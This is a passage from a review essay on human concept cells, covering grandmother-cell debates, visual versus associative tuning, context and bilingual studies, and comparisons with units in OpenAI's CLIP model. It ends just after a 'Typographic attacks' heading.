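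A mixture of two populations of neurons could produce this pattern. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, propose that the medial temporal lobe contains such a mixture and that the vast majority of its neurons are almost silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of units respond to 4.5 percent of stimuli and the other 90 percent respond to 0.1 percent. The average is still 0.54 percent, but a session would now have about 7 responsive units, close to the real figure. About nine in ten of the units that responded to exactly one picture would come from the almost silent group. These almost silent units would be the best candidates for concept cells, yet each would still respond to 10 to 30 of the objects the person recognizes.

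Researchers who use a small set of stimuli can also miss concept cells. Niediek and colleagues point out that any unresponsive unit in their sleep study might have qualified as a concept cell if they had shown the right picture.

### The grandmother-cell dispute

The idea of a neuron for a single concept is older than the recordings. The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin used to tell students about a fictional surgeon who erased a patient's concept of "mother" by removing several thousand neurons, then moved on to grandmothers. "Grandmother cell" became the usual name for a neuron that responds to only one person or thing, though in the story each concept had thousands of neurons. If only one neuron in a billion responded to Jennifer Aniston, experimenters who record a few dozen at a time would almost certainly never find it.

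In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended grandmother cells, arguing that models with a dedicated unit for each word, object or person fit the recordings better than models that spread each concept over many shared units. In a dedicated-unit model, the unit for one word also becomes partly active when a similar word appears, so a weak response to a second item does not refute the theory. Roy defends a similar view and counts the neuron that responded to Oprah Winfrey as a concept cell, although it also responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

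Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who both worked on the 2005 study, replied that grandmother cells and distributed codes are two ends of a continuum. Researchers can rarely draw a line between them using real data, so Quian Quiroga and Kreiman recommended measuring sparseness instead. David Plaut and James McClelland, who build models of distributed codes, objected that Bowers had not said which things get their own unit. There might be one for Aniston, one for Rachel (her character in *Friends*), and one for Aniston with short hair. They also argued that a distributed code can contain very selective units, so finding them is not evidence against such a code.

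Bowers defends grandmother cells by allowing that they may respond weakly to other things. A cell's concept must then be whatever drives it most, and a hundred pictures can't establish that. Suppose a neuron responds to 50 to 150 things and an experimenter finds one of them. If all are equally easy to find, the chance that this one drives the neuron most is 2 percent or less. For example, a neuron named after Whoopi Goldberg might respond most strongly to Oprah Winfrey.

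Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, found evidence for distributed coding under what they call realistic viewing conditions. In the hippocampus, 28 percent of neurons encoded several objects and 18 percent encoded only one. In the amygdala, the figures were 30 and 19 percent. Valdez and colleagues conclude that a typical neuron codes for a considerable range of objects from several categories. In total, 46 percent of hippocampal neurons encoded at least one object, whereas only 13 percent of the units in the 2005 study responded to any picture. The two studies probably differ both in what they count as a response and in how patients viewed the objects, and a more lenient criterion for a response makes neurons look less selective.

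### Responses to associated people and things

The sparseness calculation treats stimuli as unrelated, but when a neuron responds to more than one person, those people are often connected. The Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, tested whether such pairs are coincidences. They scored the association between two people or places by comparing how many web pages mention both with how many mention each.

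In 99 sessions with 49 patients, pairs of pictures that activated the same unit had higher association scores than pairs in which only one picture activated it. This held both within categories, such as two actors, and across categories, such as an actor and a place. In 24 of the sessions, patients rated the associations themselves, and the difference for single units was larger. One hippocampal neuron responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives.

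Of the 260 single units that responded to at least one of about 100 pictures, 129 (50 percent) responded to two or more. If every unit had an independent 0.54 percent chance of responding to each picture, the figure would be about 24 percent. Associations between pictures could explain part of the excess, and the rest could arise because some units respond to a larger share of pictures than others.

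Still, a neuron that responded to one picture had only about a 4 percent chance of also responding to a second when the two were strongly associated, and a chance of 1 percent or less when they were weakly associated. Testing a neuron with only one close associate would therefore usually make it look perfectly selective. But people have many strong associations. If a patient strongly associates 50 people and things with Aniston, an Aniston neuron would respond to two of them on average, and would have an 87 percent chance of responding to at least one if the responses are independent.

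New associations have a much larger effect. In a 2015 experiment by Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried, patients learned to pair unrelated items. De Falco and colleagues report that about 40 percent of neurons in that experiment encoded the new associations. They infer from the difference between 40 and 4 percent that most neurons later lose such responses. This is plausible, but the two percentages come from different neurons and different kinds of association, and nobody followed the same neurons for months.

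These responses refute the label "Jennifer Aniston" if it means that the neuron responds to Aniston and nothing else. Widening the label to "the cast of *Friends*" doesn't fit the data either, because the neuron did not respond to the other cast members. "Aniston and Kudrow" does fit, but only because the label was chosen after seeing the results. A wider label needs to predict responses to stimuli that the experimenter has not yet shown.

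*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, the 2026 review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga, describes a neuron that responded to photographs and the written name of the actor Mr. T, and also to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three appeared in the *Rocky* films. The review interprets this as an association from the patient's own experience, because the neuron did not respond to *Rocky* characters in general. But Mr. T and Lundgren both played Rocky's opponents, so the label "Rocky's opponents" also fits all three results. A picture of Carl Weathers, who played an earlier opponent, would have tested this label.

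The third possibility is that the neuron belongs to the cell assembly for Aniston and also to the assemblies for some of her associates. This explains why the neuron responds to some associates but not to most of them. It also explains why responses cross categories. For example, one neuron responded to the inside and outside of an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*. On this account, the label names the neuron's preferred concept, or at least the one the experimenters found, and a researcher cannot be sure from the neuron's firing alone whether the patient is looking at Aniston or Kudrow.

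Patients might instead see Kudrow and think of Aniston. De Falco and colleagues use response times to argue against this. The neurons they recorded responded after an average of 253 milliseconds, whereas an earlier study found an average of 409 milliseconds when patients recalled a picture from a cue. In the pairing experiment, about half of the responses to the newly paired item came as early as those to the original item, so recall could still explain the other half.

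### Regions of visual feature space

Associated people may also look alike. De Falco and colleagues controlled for this by comparing the pictures pixel by pixel and with two other simple image measures. All three would miss that two women in differently lit photographs have similar eyes and jaws. A neuron might therefore respond to both Aniston and Kudrow because their faces are similar.

Cao, Wang and colleagues, including De Falco, tested this possibility with a better measure of resemblance in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (2025). Patients saw ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. The researchers passed the same 500 photographs through a neural network that had learned to recognize faces but had no information about the people's lives. They arranged the network's responses on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together,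 and added each neuron's firing rate for each photograph. They then shuffled the firing rates 1,000 times to find regions of the map where the neuron fired more than chance would explain.

Of 1,577 neurons, 155 responded selectively to at least one person, and 102 of these responded to more than one. For 42 of the 102, all the people who activated the neuron lay in the same region of the map, typically covering between 2 and 10 percent of it. Such a neuron would respond to any face with the right combination of features, whoever the person was.

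This account could explain many of the invariant neurons of 2005 without any concept of a person, because most of them passed the test for invariance with pictures alone. Different photographs of Aniston lie close together on the map, so a neuron whose region includes them will respond to all of them and pass. Only a response to a lookalike would show that the neuron is tuned to a region of the map rather than to Aniston, and few sessions include a lookalike. If a session has 20 other faces, spread evenly over the map, a region that covers 2 percent of the map would contain none of them in about two sessions out of three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

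Two further experiments support the visual account. In one, 61 of 658 neurons had regions for computer-generated faces, about which patients knew nothing. In the other, patients saw photographs of strangers. Some of these faces fell inside the regions found with celebrities, and the 26 neurons that could be tested on such faces fired more for them than for strangers' faces outside the regions. The difference was small, about 0.18 standard deviations.

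Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, extended the method to objects and found regions in 89 of 874 neurons. Their most informative case is a photograph from the category "apple" that showed an indoor scene. The network placed it among the chairs, and a neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this picture but not to other apples. This is strong evidence that the neuron's response did not depend on the picture's label, but weaker evidence against the neuron representing a concept, because the patient saw a room and the neuron may have responded to the idea of a room or furniture.

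The same ambiguity affects the map. Networks that learn to recognize objects place members of a category together, so closeness on their maps partly reflects meaning. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial network with a map built from activity in the patients' own visual cortex. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe had regions on this map too. But the researchers describe the objects within a region as similar in both appearance and concept, so the result cannot show which similarity the neurons respond to.

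The face study separates visual similarity from conceptual association most directly. Five patients rated how much each pair of celebrities looked alike and how closely they associated the two people. The ratings were correlated (r = 0.40 on average), so an effect of one can be mistaken for an effect of the other. Among 62 neurons that responded to several people, visual similarity alone explained the responses of 16, conceptual association alone explained 6, both explained 21 and neither explained 19. Cao and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of coding coexist, and they do not claim that all concept cells are visual.

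### The reply, and what the timing shows

Arruda and Quian Quiroga's review raises several objections to the face study. The study used only one trial per stimulus and a weak threshold of two standard deviations, so many responses could be false positives. The regions look arbitrary, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. The responses come too late for visual perception, and conceptual relationships among the faces could have produced the regions.

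The objection about thresholds has merit. The first step in selecting neurons was a statistical test that 5 percent of the 1,577 neurons, or about 79, would pass by chance. The second step required the response to at least one person to exceed the neuron's average by two standard deviations. With 50 people, random variation usually produces at least one such response, so this step would remove only some of the 79. Up to half of the 155 selective neurons could therefore be false positives, and some of the 19 unexplained ones probably are. The complaint about single trials is weaker, because each person appeared in ten photographs. Random responses would also tend to scatter across the map, and they would not predict responses to new faces. However, the prediction for new faces was weak, which supports the complaint that the regions fit loosely.

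The review's objection about timing relies on the wrong group of neurons, because the 438-millisecond latency it cites comes from neurons that responded to a single person. The neurons with visual regions responded after 264 milliseconds and those that followed conceptual associations after 387, which is the order the visual account predicts. But De Falco and colleagues found a latency of 253 milliseconds for responses to associated people, so a latency in this range is compatible with either account.

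Conceptual relationships poorly explain why neurons respond to computer-generated faces and strangers. Visual regions cannot explain why a neuron responds to Mr. T's written name, or to both an airplane and an actor. The best evidence against a purely visual account is the pairing experiment, in which learning a new association changes a neuron's response to the same picture.

### Stimuli that would separate the accounts

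An experimenter could choose stimuli for which the two accounts predict different results. The table shows this approach for a neuron that responds to several photographs of Aniston.

| Stimulus | If the neuron has a visual region | If the neuron responds to the person |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who looks very like her | Response | No response, unless the patient mistakes the stranger for her |
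| Aniston in a disguise that the patient sees through | Weak or no response | Response |
| Her written name | No response | Response in some neurons |
| Close associates who look nothing like her | No response | Response to a few of them |
| An unrelated face, before and after the patient learns a link with her | No change | Response may appear after learning |

The lookalike stranger and the dissimilar associates are most useful together, because they reverse the usual correlation between looking alike and being associated. The face study's photographs of strangers included identical twins, who look alike, and married couples, who may not look alike. An experimenter could teach a patient that two dissimilar strangers are married and that two similar ones have never met, then test whether a neuron's responses depend on appearance or on the learned relationship. Each stimulus would need 20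 or 30 presentations, and the experimenter would have to set the threshold in advance.

If a neuron responds to photographs of Jennifer Aniston but not to her written name, it may be tuned to a range of visual features that includes hers, or the name may activate a different part of the cell assembly that represents her. A response to a stranger who looks like her would favour the first explanation.

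### From a hundred pictures to millions of inputs

AI researchers avoid several of these problems. They can measure every unit in a model, run the model on millions of texts and repeat an input without the noise in a living neuron's responses. If a "deception" feature stays inactive on a million randomly chosen texts unrelated to deception, they can be 95 percent confident that it is active on fewer than about three in a million such texts.

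That bound applies only to texts from the same source. Suppose one text in 10 million is an engineer's sincere but mistaken assurance that a part is safe, which resembles deception but isn't. A random sample of a million would contain no such text about 90 percent of the time. A company that uses the model to answer customers' questions about spare parts might encounter one every day. A sample of 100 million would help with this case, but not with kinds of conversation missing from the collection.

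Researchers therefore still have to choose inputs that distinguish one label from another, or search for inputs that contradict the label. For the deception feature, the engineer's honest mistake corresponds to the stranger who looks like Aniston, and a factual report on a fraud trial corresponds to Lisa Kudrow. A lie told without the usual vocabulary of lying corresponds to Aniston in disguise.

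## Human neurons tested across stories, tasks and languages

The experiments with pictures and names presented each stimulus alone. In daily life, people meet a friend at a wedding, read about her in a letter or hear someone call her "she". A neuron that represents the friend should respond in all these settings. In rats and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change, so human neurons might do the same.

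### Two stories about one person

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether context changes neurons' responses in nine patients over 21 sessions. They chose two people, at least one of whom had activated a neuron during screening, and wrote two short stories about each. Five sessions used places instead of people. Each story had a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who compliments the narrator's shirt. The other story about Chan had a different time, place and event but used the same picture of him.

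Patients saw all four stories as pictures with sentences. They then saw only the picture for each story's time and had 12 seconds to retell the story aloud. They repeated this cycle 10 to 15 times. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes after the picture of the person in the story appeared during learning, and around when the patient said that person's name during recall.

Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places during learning. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories. The researchers could analyse 22 of these units during recall. Sixteen still distinguished the two people or places, and none distinguished the stories.

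During learning, a decoder that used all the units in a session identified the person correctly 84 percent of the time and the story 46 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent for both. The story result is hard to interpret alone because the decoder had to group a story about Chan with an unrelated story about someone else. Another decoder, which chose among all four stories, was correct 39 percent of the time. Identifying the right person 84 percent of the time and then choosing randomly between that person's two stories would give 42 percent, so the activity seems to have carried little information about the story, even when the person was the same.

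Both stories used the same picture, so a neuron tuned to the picture's visual features would also have passed the test during learning. The recall results weaken this explanation, because the patients named the person without seeing the picture. However, they had seen it many times by then and may have imagined it.

### Why a missing difference does not prove sameness

Like the 2020 study of pictures and names, this experiment could have missed real differences. By a rough calculation, the response to the preferred person had to change by about 1.4 standard deviations with 15 trials per story, or 1.7 with 10, for Rey and colleagues' main test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For a neuron like the 2020 study's Jackie Chan neuron, that means a fall from about 14 spikes per second to about 6 in one story.

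Rey and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which drug researchers use to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that two responses are the same until the data show otherwise, but in an equivalence test they assume that the responses differ by at least some margin, d₀. They call the responses equivalent if the data reject both a difference of +d₀ or more and a difference of −d₀ or less. If the data show neither a difference nor equivalence, the result is inconclusive. At least 95 percent of the comparisons without a significant difference passed the equivalence test.

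How much this means depends on the margin. Rey and colleagues calculated it, in standard deviations, from n, the number of trials per story:

d₀ = (z₁ + z₂) · √(2/n)

Here z₁ depends on the accepted risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, and z₂ on the accepted risk of missing it when the responses are the same. With risks of 5 and 20 percent, one of several settings the researchers tried, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 1.28, so the margin is 1.1 standard deviations for 15 trials and 1.3 for 10. For the Jackie Chan neuron, that would be 6 to 7.5 spikes per second. The test could therefore rule out that the response disappeared in one story, but not that it fell from 14 to 10 spikes per second.

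This formula also widens the margin when there are fewer trials, so researchers can still conclude from a small experiment that responses are equivalent. If they instead fixed the margin in advance at half a standard deviation, they would need about 70 trials per story.

### The same picture under five questions

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) varied the question patients answered about the same pictures. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients and chose four pictures for each session through screening. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?". The patient then saw two of the pictures in turn and chose the one that best answered the question. Over 300 trials, each picture appeared 30 times with each question.

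The researchers found 597 "stimulus neurons", whose firing varied with the picture. The firing of 73 of these (12 percent) also varied with the question. In 50 neurons, 31 of them stimulus neurons, the question changed the response to some pictures more than to others. Altogether, 86 of the 597 stimulus neurons (14 percent) depended on the question in at least one of these ways.

One neuron responded only to a picture of a hamburger, but it responded more strongly when the patient was asked when they had last seen the item in real life. If we count the question as part of the form, this neuron is tolerant but not strictly invariant. Another neuron responded to a train only when the patient was asked which image was brighter. It isn't tolerant, because it did not respond selectively to the train under the other four questions.

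Such combinations had little effect on the recordings as a whole. Bausch and colleagues found that the picture explained 11.4 percent of the variation in firing, the question 5.9 percent and their combination 3.6 percent, compared with an average of 3.4 percent in shuffled data. They describe 88 percent of stimulus neurons as invariant to context, but this figure counts every neuron without a significant overall effect of the question, so it could include neurons that the question affected too weakly for the test to detect.

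### How far the two results conflict

| | Rey and colleagues | Bausch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The story around the person or place | The question about the picture |
| Contexts per item | 2 | 5 |
| Presentations per item in each context | 10–15 | 30 |
| Significance threshold | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Neurons tuned to an item | 33 | 597 |
| Tuned neurons that varied with context | 1 (3%) | 86 (14%) |

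In both studies, most tuned neurons showed no detectable effect of context, but the share that showed an effect differed. Bausch and colleagues found an overall effect of the question in 21 percent of stimulus neurons in the hippocampus and 8 percent in the amygdala. At those rates, Rey and colleagues' 19 hippocampal and 14 amygdala neurons should have included about five whose responses varied with the story. The probability of finding one or none would be about 1 in 40, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

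Statistical power probably explains some of the gap. Bausch and colleagues could usually detect a change of about half a standard deviation if one question changed a neuron's response to all four pictures. If the question changed only the response to the preferred picture, they would need a change of about 1.3 standard deviations, only slightly less than the story experiment required.

The studies differ more sharply on neurons that were not tuned to any item. About 5 percent of these varied with the question, whereas none of the 704 in the story experiment varied with the story. A threshold of 0.01 should have produced about seven false positives among the 704, so finding none suggests that the analysis was stricter than its threshold implies, perhaps because a neuron also had to respond clearly to count.

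The two kinds of context also make different demands on the patient. Christmas does not change how someone looks at a picture of Jackie Chan, but a question about a hamburger can make a patient judge its brightness or remember a meal. Bausch and colleagues call context interactive if it changes how a person processes an item, and independent if it accompanies the item without doing so. Both results could be correct if human neurons seldom respond to changes in the background but more often to changes in what the person is thinking about. To test this, researchers would have to vary both kinds of context while recording the same neurons.

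### A change of task

Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, followed 1,173 neurons in five patients through two very different tasks. The patients first watched pictures of famous faces or of objects and pressed a key when a picture was repeated. They then played a video game in which they walked along a virtual beach, opened treasure chests and tried to remember where they had found each item.

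Of the 102 neurons that responded to faces in the picture task, 31 (30 percent) also responded when a chest revealed an item. Of the 69 that responded to objects, 15 (22 percent) did so. Both overlaps were larger than expected by chance. Other neurons seemed to respond to something different in the game than in the picture task. Of the 69 that responded to objects, 17 fired at particular stages of the game, such as on the way to the first or third chest, compared with about nine expected by chance. There was no such excess in the face version.

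These results are weak evidence that a neuron's concept changes with the task. A neuron counted as responsive if its firing changed after pictures in general, so the comparison did not test whether a neuron's preference for one person later switched to another or disappeared. The threshold was also so lenient that about 28 of the 565 neurons in the object version would pass it by chance in the picture task, and these false positives would rarely respond again in the game. In Rey and colleagues' study, 31 of the 33 tuned neurons kept their preference when patients looked at the pictures without learning a story, but this was a much smaller change of task.

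### Pronouns

Context sometimes determines which concept a word refers to. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2024) recorded from the hippocampus while patients read. Neurons selective for a particular noun became active again when the patient reached a pronoun that referred to it.

*How Brain Cells Link Pronouns to Nouns in Memory* (Balasubramanian, 2024) gives the example of a sentence in which Donald Trump and Kamala Harris walk into a bar and "she" sits down. A neuron that represents Harris should respond to "she", but not to "he" in a version where Trump sits down. Both versions name both people, so activity left over from reading the names could not explain the difference. A neuron that represents women in general would also pass this test, so the experiment would also need sentences in which "she" refers to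 another woman.

Averaging over every sentence containing "she" would mislead a researcher. The Harris neuron would appear to respond weakly and unreliably to a common word, while a neuron that simply detected the word "she" would look perfectly consistent. In the definitions of tolerance and strict invariance, the concept c therefore has to be what the word refers to in its sentence. Experimenters should test invariance by changing the setting and keeping the referent, and selectivity by keeping the word and changing the referent.

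*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports that neurons in the left prefrontal cortex responded to a word's meaning in its sentence, regardless of how the word sounded.

### English and Spanish

Translation changes a word's sound and spelling but keeps most of its meaning. But it is little use for testing a Jennifer Aniston neuron, because her name is the same in English and Spanish. Researchers need to use common words instead.

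Yan, Chavez and colleagues (2026), in *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons in four bilingual people who had learned both languages by about age five. The participants listened to matched stories and podcasts for about two hours in each language, read short matched phrases aloud and talked with native speakers.

A few neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and "amigos". Yan (2026), in *The tower that never fell*, puts their share at a handful in every hundred. A 5 percent significance threshold would produce about that many by chance, so the evidence for them depends on how strict the test was. The preprint's abstract calls them "putative translation neurons". For most neurons, the kinds of words that raised firing in English were largely unrelated to those that raised it in Spanish.

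The researchers then treated the responses of all the neurons to each word as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and measured the distances between points. Words that were close together in English, such as "cat" and "dog", had translations that were close together in Spanish. The pattern of distances, called the population geometry, was similar in the two languages, and nearly the same neurons contributed to it in both.

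An invented example with two neurons shows how distances can survive when the tuning of each neuron does not:

| Word | Neuron 1, English | Neuron 2, English | Neuron 1, Spanish | Neuron 2, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog / perro | 7 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| cat / gato | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| door / puerta | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| table / mesa | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Only neuron 1 separates animals from furniture and fittings in English, and only neuron 2 does in Spanish. Yet the distances from "dog" to "cat" and from "dog" to "door" are 2 and 5 in both languages, because the Spanish points are the English points rotated by 90 degrees. Yan and colleagues similarly describe the two languages in the real data as sharing a geometry but using different "readout axes", the directions along which activity distinguishes meanings. They suggest that this may stop the languages from interfering with each other.

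Four people and two related languages are a small basis for a general claim. Brain scans of people who speak both English and Chinese, which are unrelated, provide some support. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations*, found that the two languages largely shared representations of meaning, with finer differences between them. But scans measure the combined activity of many neurons, so they cannot show whether individual neurons keep the same tuning in both languages.

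### Training a decoder in one condition and testing it in another

Cross-condition generalisation is a standard test of whether a population of neurons represents something abstractly. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates it with red and blue triangles and circles. A researcher trains a linear decoder to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes. The decoder classifies each shape from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. If it also works on blue shapes, the population represents shape independently of colour.

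This is harder than ordinary decoding. Suppose each of the four coloured shapes produces its own random pattern of activity. A decoder trained on some trials of all four can learn which patterns belong to triangles and classify new trials correctly, but one trained only on red shapes has no basis for classifying blue ones. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) therefore say that a population represents a variable in an abstract format only if a decoder generalises to conditions left out of its training.

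In one experiment, monkeys learned two sets of rules for the same four images. The rules switched without warning, and after experiencing the change with one or more images, the monkeys inferred it for the others and adjusted their responses. Neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas represented the current set of rules in an abstract format. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference behavior* (2023) found that the hippocampus in human patients represented several task variables in this way at once, but only after the patients had learned to make this kind of inference. It made little difference whether they learned by trial and error or from verbal instructions.

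Bausch and colleagues ran the same kind of test and also found that neurons' responses generalised. A decoder trained to identify the four pictures under some questions was 99.5 percent accurate under other questions. A decoder trained to identify the question from responses to some pictures was 76 percent accurate with other pictures, compared with 20 percent by chance. The picture result shows generalisation across questions but not across different forms of the same item, because each item had only one picture.

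A decoder can also fail systematically. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* describes a decoder trained on hippocampal activity to tell whether a player was on the left or right of a screen. When the researchers used it to decode the position of the prey the player had chosen to chase, it was right 73 percent of the time. For the prey the player had not chosen, it was right only 32 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected by chance. The neural population represented that prey's position in roughly the opposite direction to the player's own.

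A decoder trained in one language may not generalise to another, even if the distances between words are preserved. In the two-neuron example, the best decoder trained on English would label a word an animal if neuron 1's response exceeded 4.5. It would be right for all four English words but only two of the four Spanish ones, which is no better than guessing. The different readout axes in the bilingual study suggest that real decoders would also lose accuracy when applied to the other language. To use the shared geometry, the rest of the brain would need either a separate readout for each language or a way to undo the rotation.

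### Populations or single neurons

Some researchers conclude that populations of neurons, rather than single neurons, represent abstract concepts. In a statement from Baylor College of Medicine, Yan says that "bilingual meaning is an emergent property of neural populations". On this view, looking for a neuron that represents "dog" is a mistake, because the concept consists of a pattern of activity across many neurons and that pattern's relations to other patterns.

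In *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, Yan and Hayden (2026) make a similar case within one language. They recorded 498 hippocampal neurons while fifteen patients listened to six true stories. Individual neurons responded to many unrelated words, and their tuning differed more between stories than between random halves of the same story. The distances between words were partly preserved across stories, with an average correlation of 0.21, compared with about zero for mismatched words.

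This appears to contradict Rey and colleagues, who found that neurons did not change between stories. But Yan and Hayden estimated tuning from thousands of different words in natural speech, while Rey and colleagues presented the same person repeatedly. Two halves of one story also share more vocabulary than two different stories do, so a neuron with fixed tuning could seem to change between stories if the researchers' model of its tuning fitted some words better than others.

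The studies also sampled different neurons. Rey and colleagues used screening to find people or places that activated at least one neuron. Yan and Hayden recorded whatever neurons the wires picked up while patients heard stories not chosen to suit those neurons. At the sparseness of 0.54 percent estimated in 2006, only two or three of 498 neurons would respond to any one thing in a story, and the story might mention it only a few times. Yan and Hayden's recordings did not match simulated populations made up entirely of concept cells. This is good evidence that most hippocampal neurons are not concept cells, but it doesn't show that none are. Yan and Hayden accept this and suggest that concept cells may lie at one end of a continuum.

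Defenders of single-neuron representation can also explain how a population's activity might vary with context when the responses of its individual neurons do not. Rey and colleagues propose that remembering a meeting with a friend in Paris activates one assembly of neurons for the friend and another for Paris, while remembering a meeting with her in Rome activates the same assembly for the friend and a different one for Rome. The population's activity would differ between the two memories, although each neuron in the friend's assembly would respond the same way in both.

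Cross-condition generalisation cannot decide between the two positions. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a population would generalise perfectly if some neurons responded only to shape and others only to colour, but also if every neuron responded to a mixture of the two that stayed the same in every condition. Neurons that responded to a single variable were rare in their recordings, which favours mixed responses in that task. But generalisation in a population can develop together with generalisation in its neurons. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* measured how well a neuron's preference between two contexts in one set of stimuli predicted its preference in another set. The correlation rose from −0.15 at the start of learning to 0.37 at the end, when a decoder also generalised between the sets.

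The disagreement narrows if "unit" can mean either a neuron or a direction in the population's activity. A linear decoder adds up the activity of many neurons with fixed weights, and a neuron that receives their output could do something similar. If one set of weights identifies dogs in both English and Spanish, a direction represents dogs in both languages, even if no recorded neuron does. If only the distances between activity patterns are shared across the languages, there may be no such direction. AI researchers who test a sparse autoencoder's feature are testing this kind of direction, so evidence that individual neurons change their tuning does not settle whether the feature is invariant.

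## Model units tested with images and text

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, matches pictures with captions. Its image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder is a second network that does the same for a caption. Training on pictures and captions from the internet adjusts both networks so that a picture's embedding is closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. A photograph of Spider-Man and a photograph of a poster with his name on it often have similar captions, which pushes the image encoder towards giving them similar embeddings.

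*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP's units with the human neurons that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded in 2005. The CLIP counterpart to the Halle Berry neuron responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". A unit from an older image classifier responded to photographed faces, but not significantly to drawn faces or text. Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston unit in CLIP, though a unit for the television series *Friends* fires for her.

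### Labels from pictures, drawings and written names

Goh and colleagues focused on the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized CLIP image encoder, which has about 2,560 units. To label a unit, they looked at the pictures from a large collection that activated it most, an artificial picture optimized to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when shown as images. They judged 38 of a sample of 50 units interpretable. Nine others responded to several different things, and they could not make sense of the other three.

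All these units belong to CLIP's image encoder, so "text" here means a picture of text. The Spider-Man unit receives the word "spider" as pixels, not as a token. Patients in the human experiments also saw written names on a screen. But the image encoder has no equivalent of the spoken name, which reaches the brain through hearing. Goh and colleagues suggested that the closest parallel would be the text encoder's response to a caption, but they considered agreement between the two encoders less interesting because CLIP's training directly rewards it.

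CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes, and some places, with combinations of units rather than a separate unit for each. For example, OpenAI's researchers reported that CLIP could often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco unit.

### How much activity falls outside the label

The researchers examined a unit for Donald Trump most closely. They divided its activation range into evenly spaced bands, sampled pictures from each band, and labelled about 650 pictures by hand without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. Over 90 percent of the pictures with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

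Goh and colleagues did not estimate this share for all of the unit's activity, where it is probably much larger. They report that the number of activations falls roughly exponentially as their strength increases. Suppose, as a hypothetical rate, that the number of pictures halves with every additional 5 standard deviations. Only 1 in 64 of the pictures that activate the unit would then exceed 30 standard deviations, so the 90 percent figure would apply to less than 2 percent of its activity.

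A unit can also respond to different things at different strengths. One that the researchers labelled East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium strength, which is much more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. A label based on the pictures that activate the unit most strongly would not reflect this, and an engineer who set a low threshold would build an ethnicity detector without knowing it.

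For the Trump unit, the researchers also measured responses to photographs of eleven public figures, each giving a speech at a microphone. Keeping the setting similar while changing the person made this a good control. Photographs of Trump activated the unit most, while those of close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly. Goh and colleagues observe that the unit seems to respond more strongly to someone the more closely people associate them with Trump.

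In the human recordings, by contrast, a neuron that responded to one person seldom responded to that person's close associates. The Trump unit seems to respond to a whole topic centred on Trump. Goh and colleagues take a similar view of CLIP's units in general, comparing them with the topic features of language models. They avoid the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into the units.

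Some units seem to have acquired their topics through spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another, apparently for angels, responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Goh and colleagues do not rule out coincidence for units like the first. If spelling is the cause, the unit responds to different things because their names are similar. A test with one photograph of Philadelphia and the city's written name would not reveal this, because the unit would respond to both, so the experimenter would also have to show a picture of the Philippines.

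The best CLIP units do well by the standard of the human picture-and-name tests. They respond to varied photographs and drawings, as the 2005 neurons did, and to written names, as only a few of those neurons did. But the human study also compared each neuron with random groups of pictures and counted how many neurons passed. Goh and colleagues could interpret 76 percent of units, but that figure includes units for colours and art styles and doesn't show how many units respond to both a thing and its name.

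### Typographic attacks

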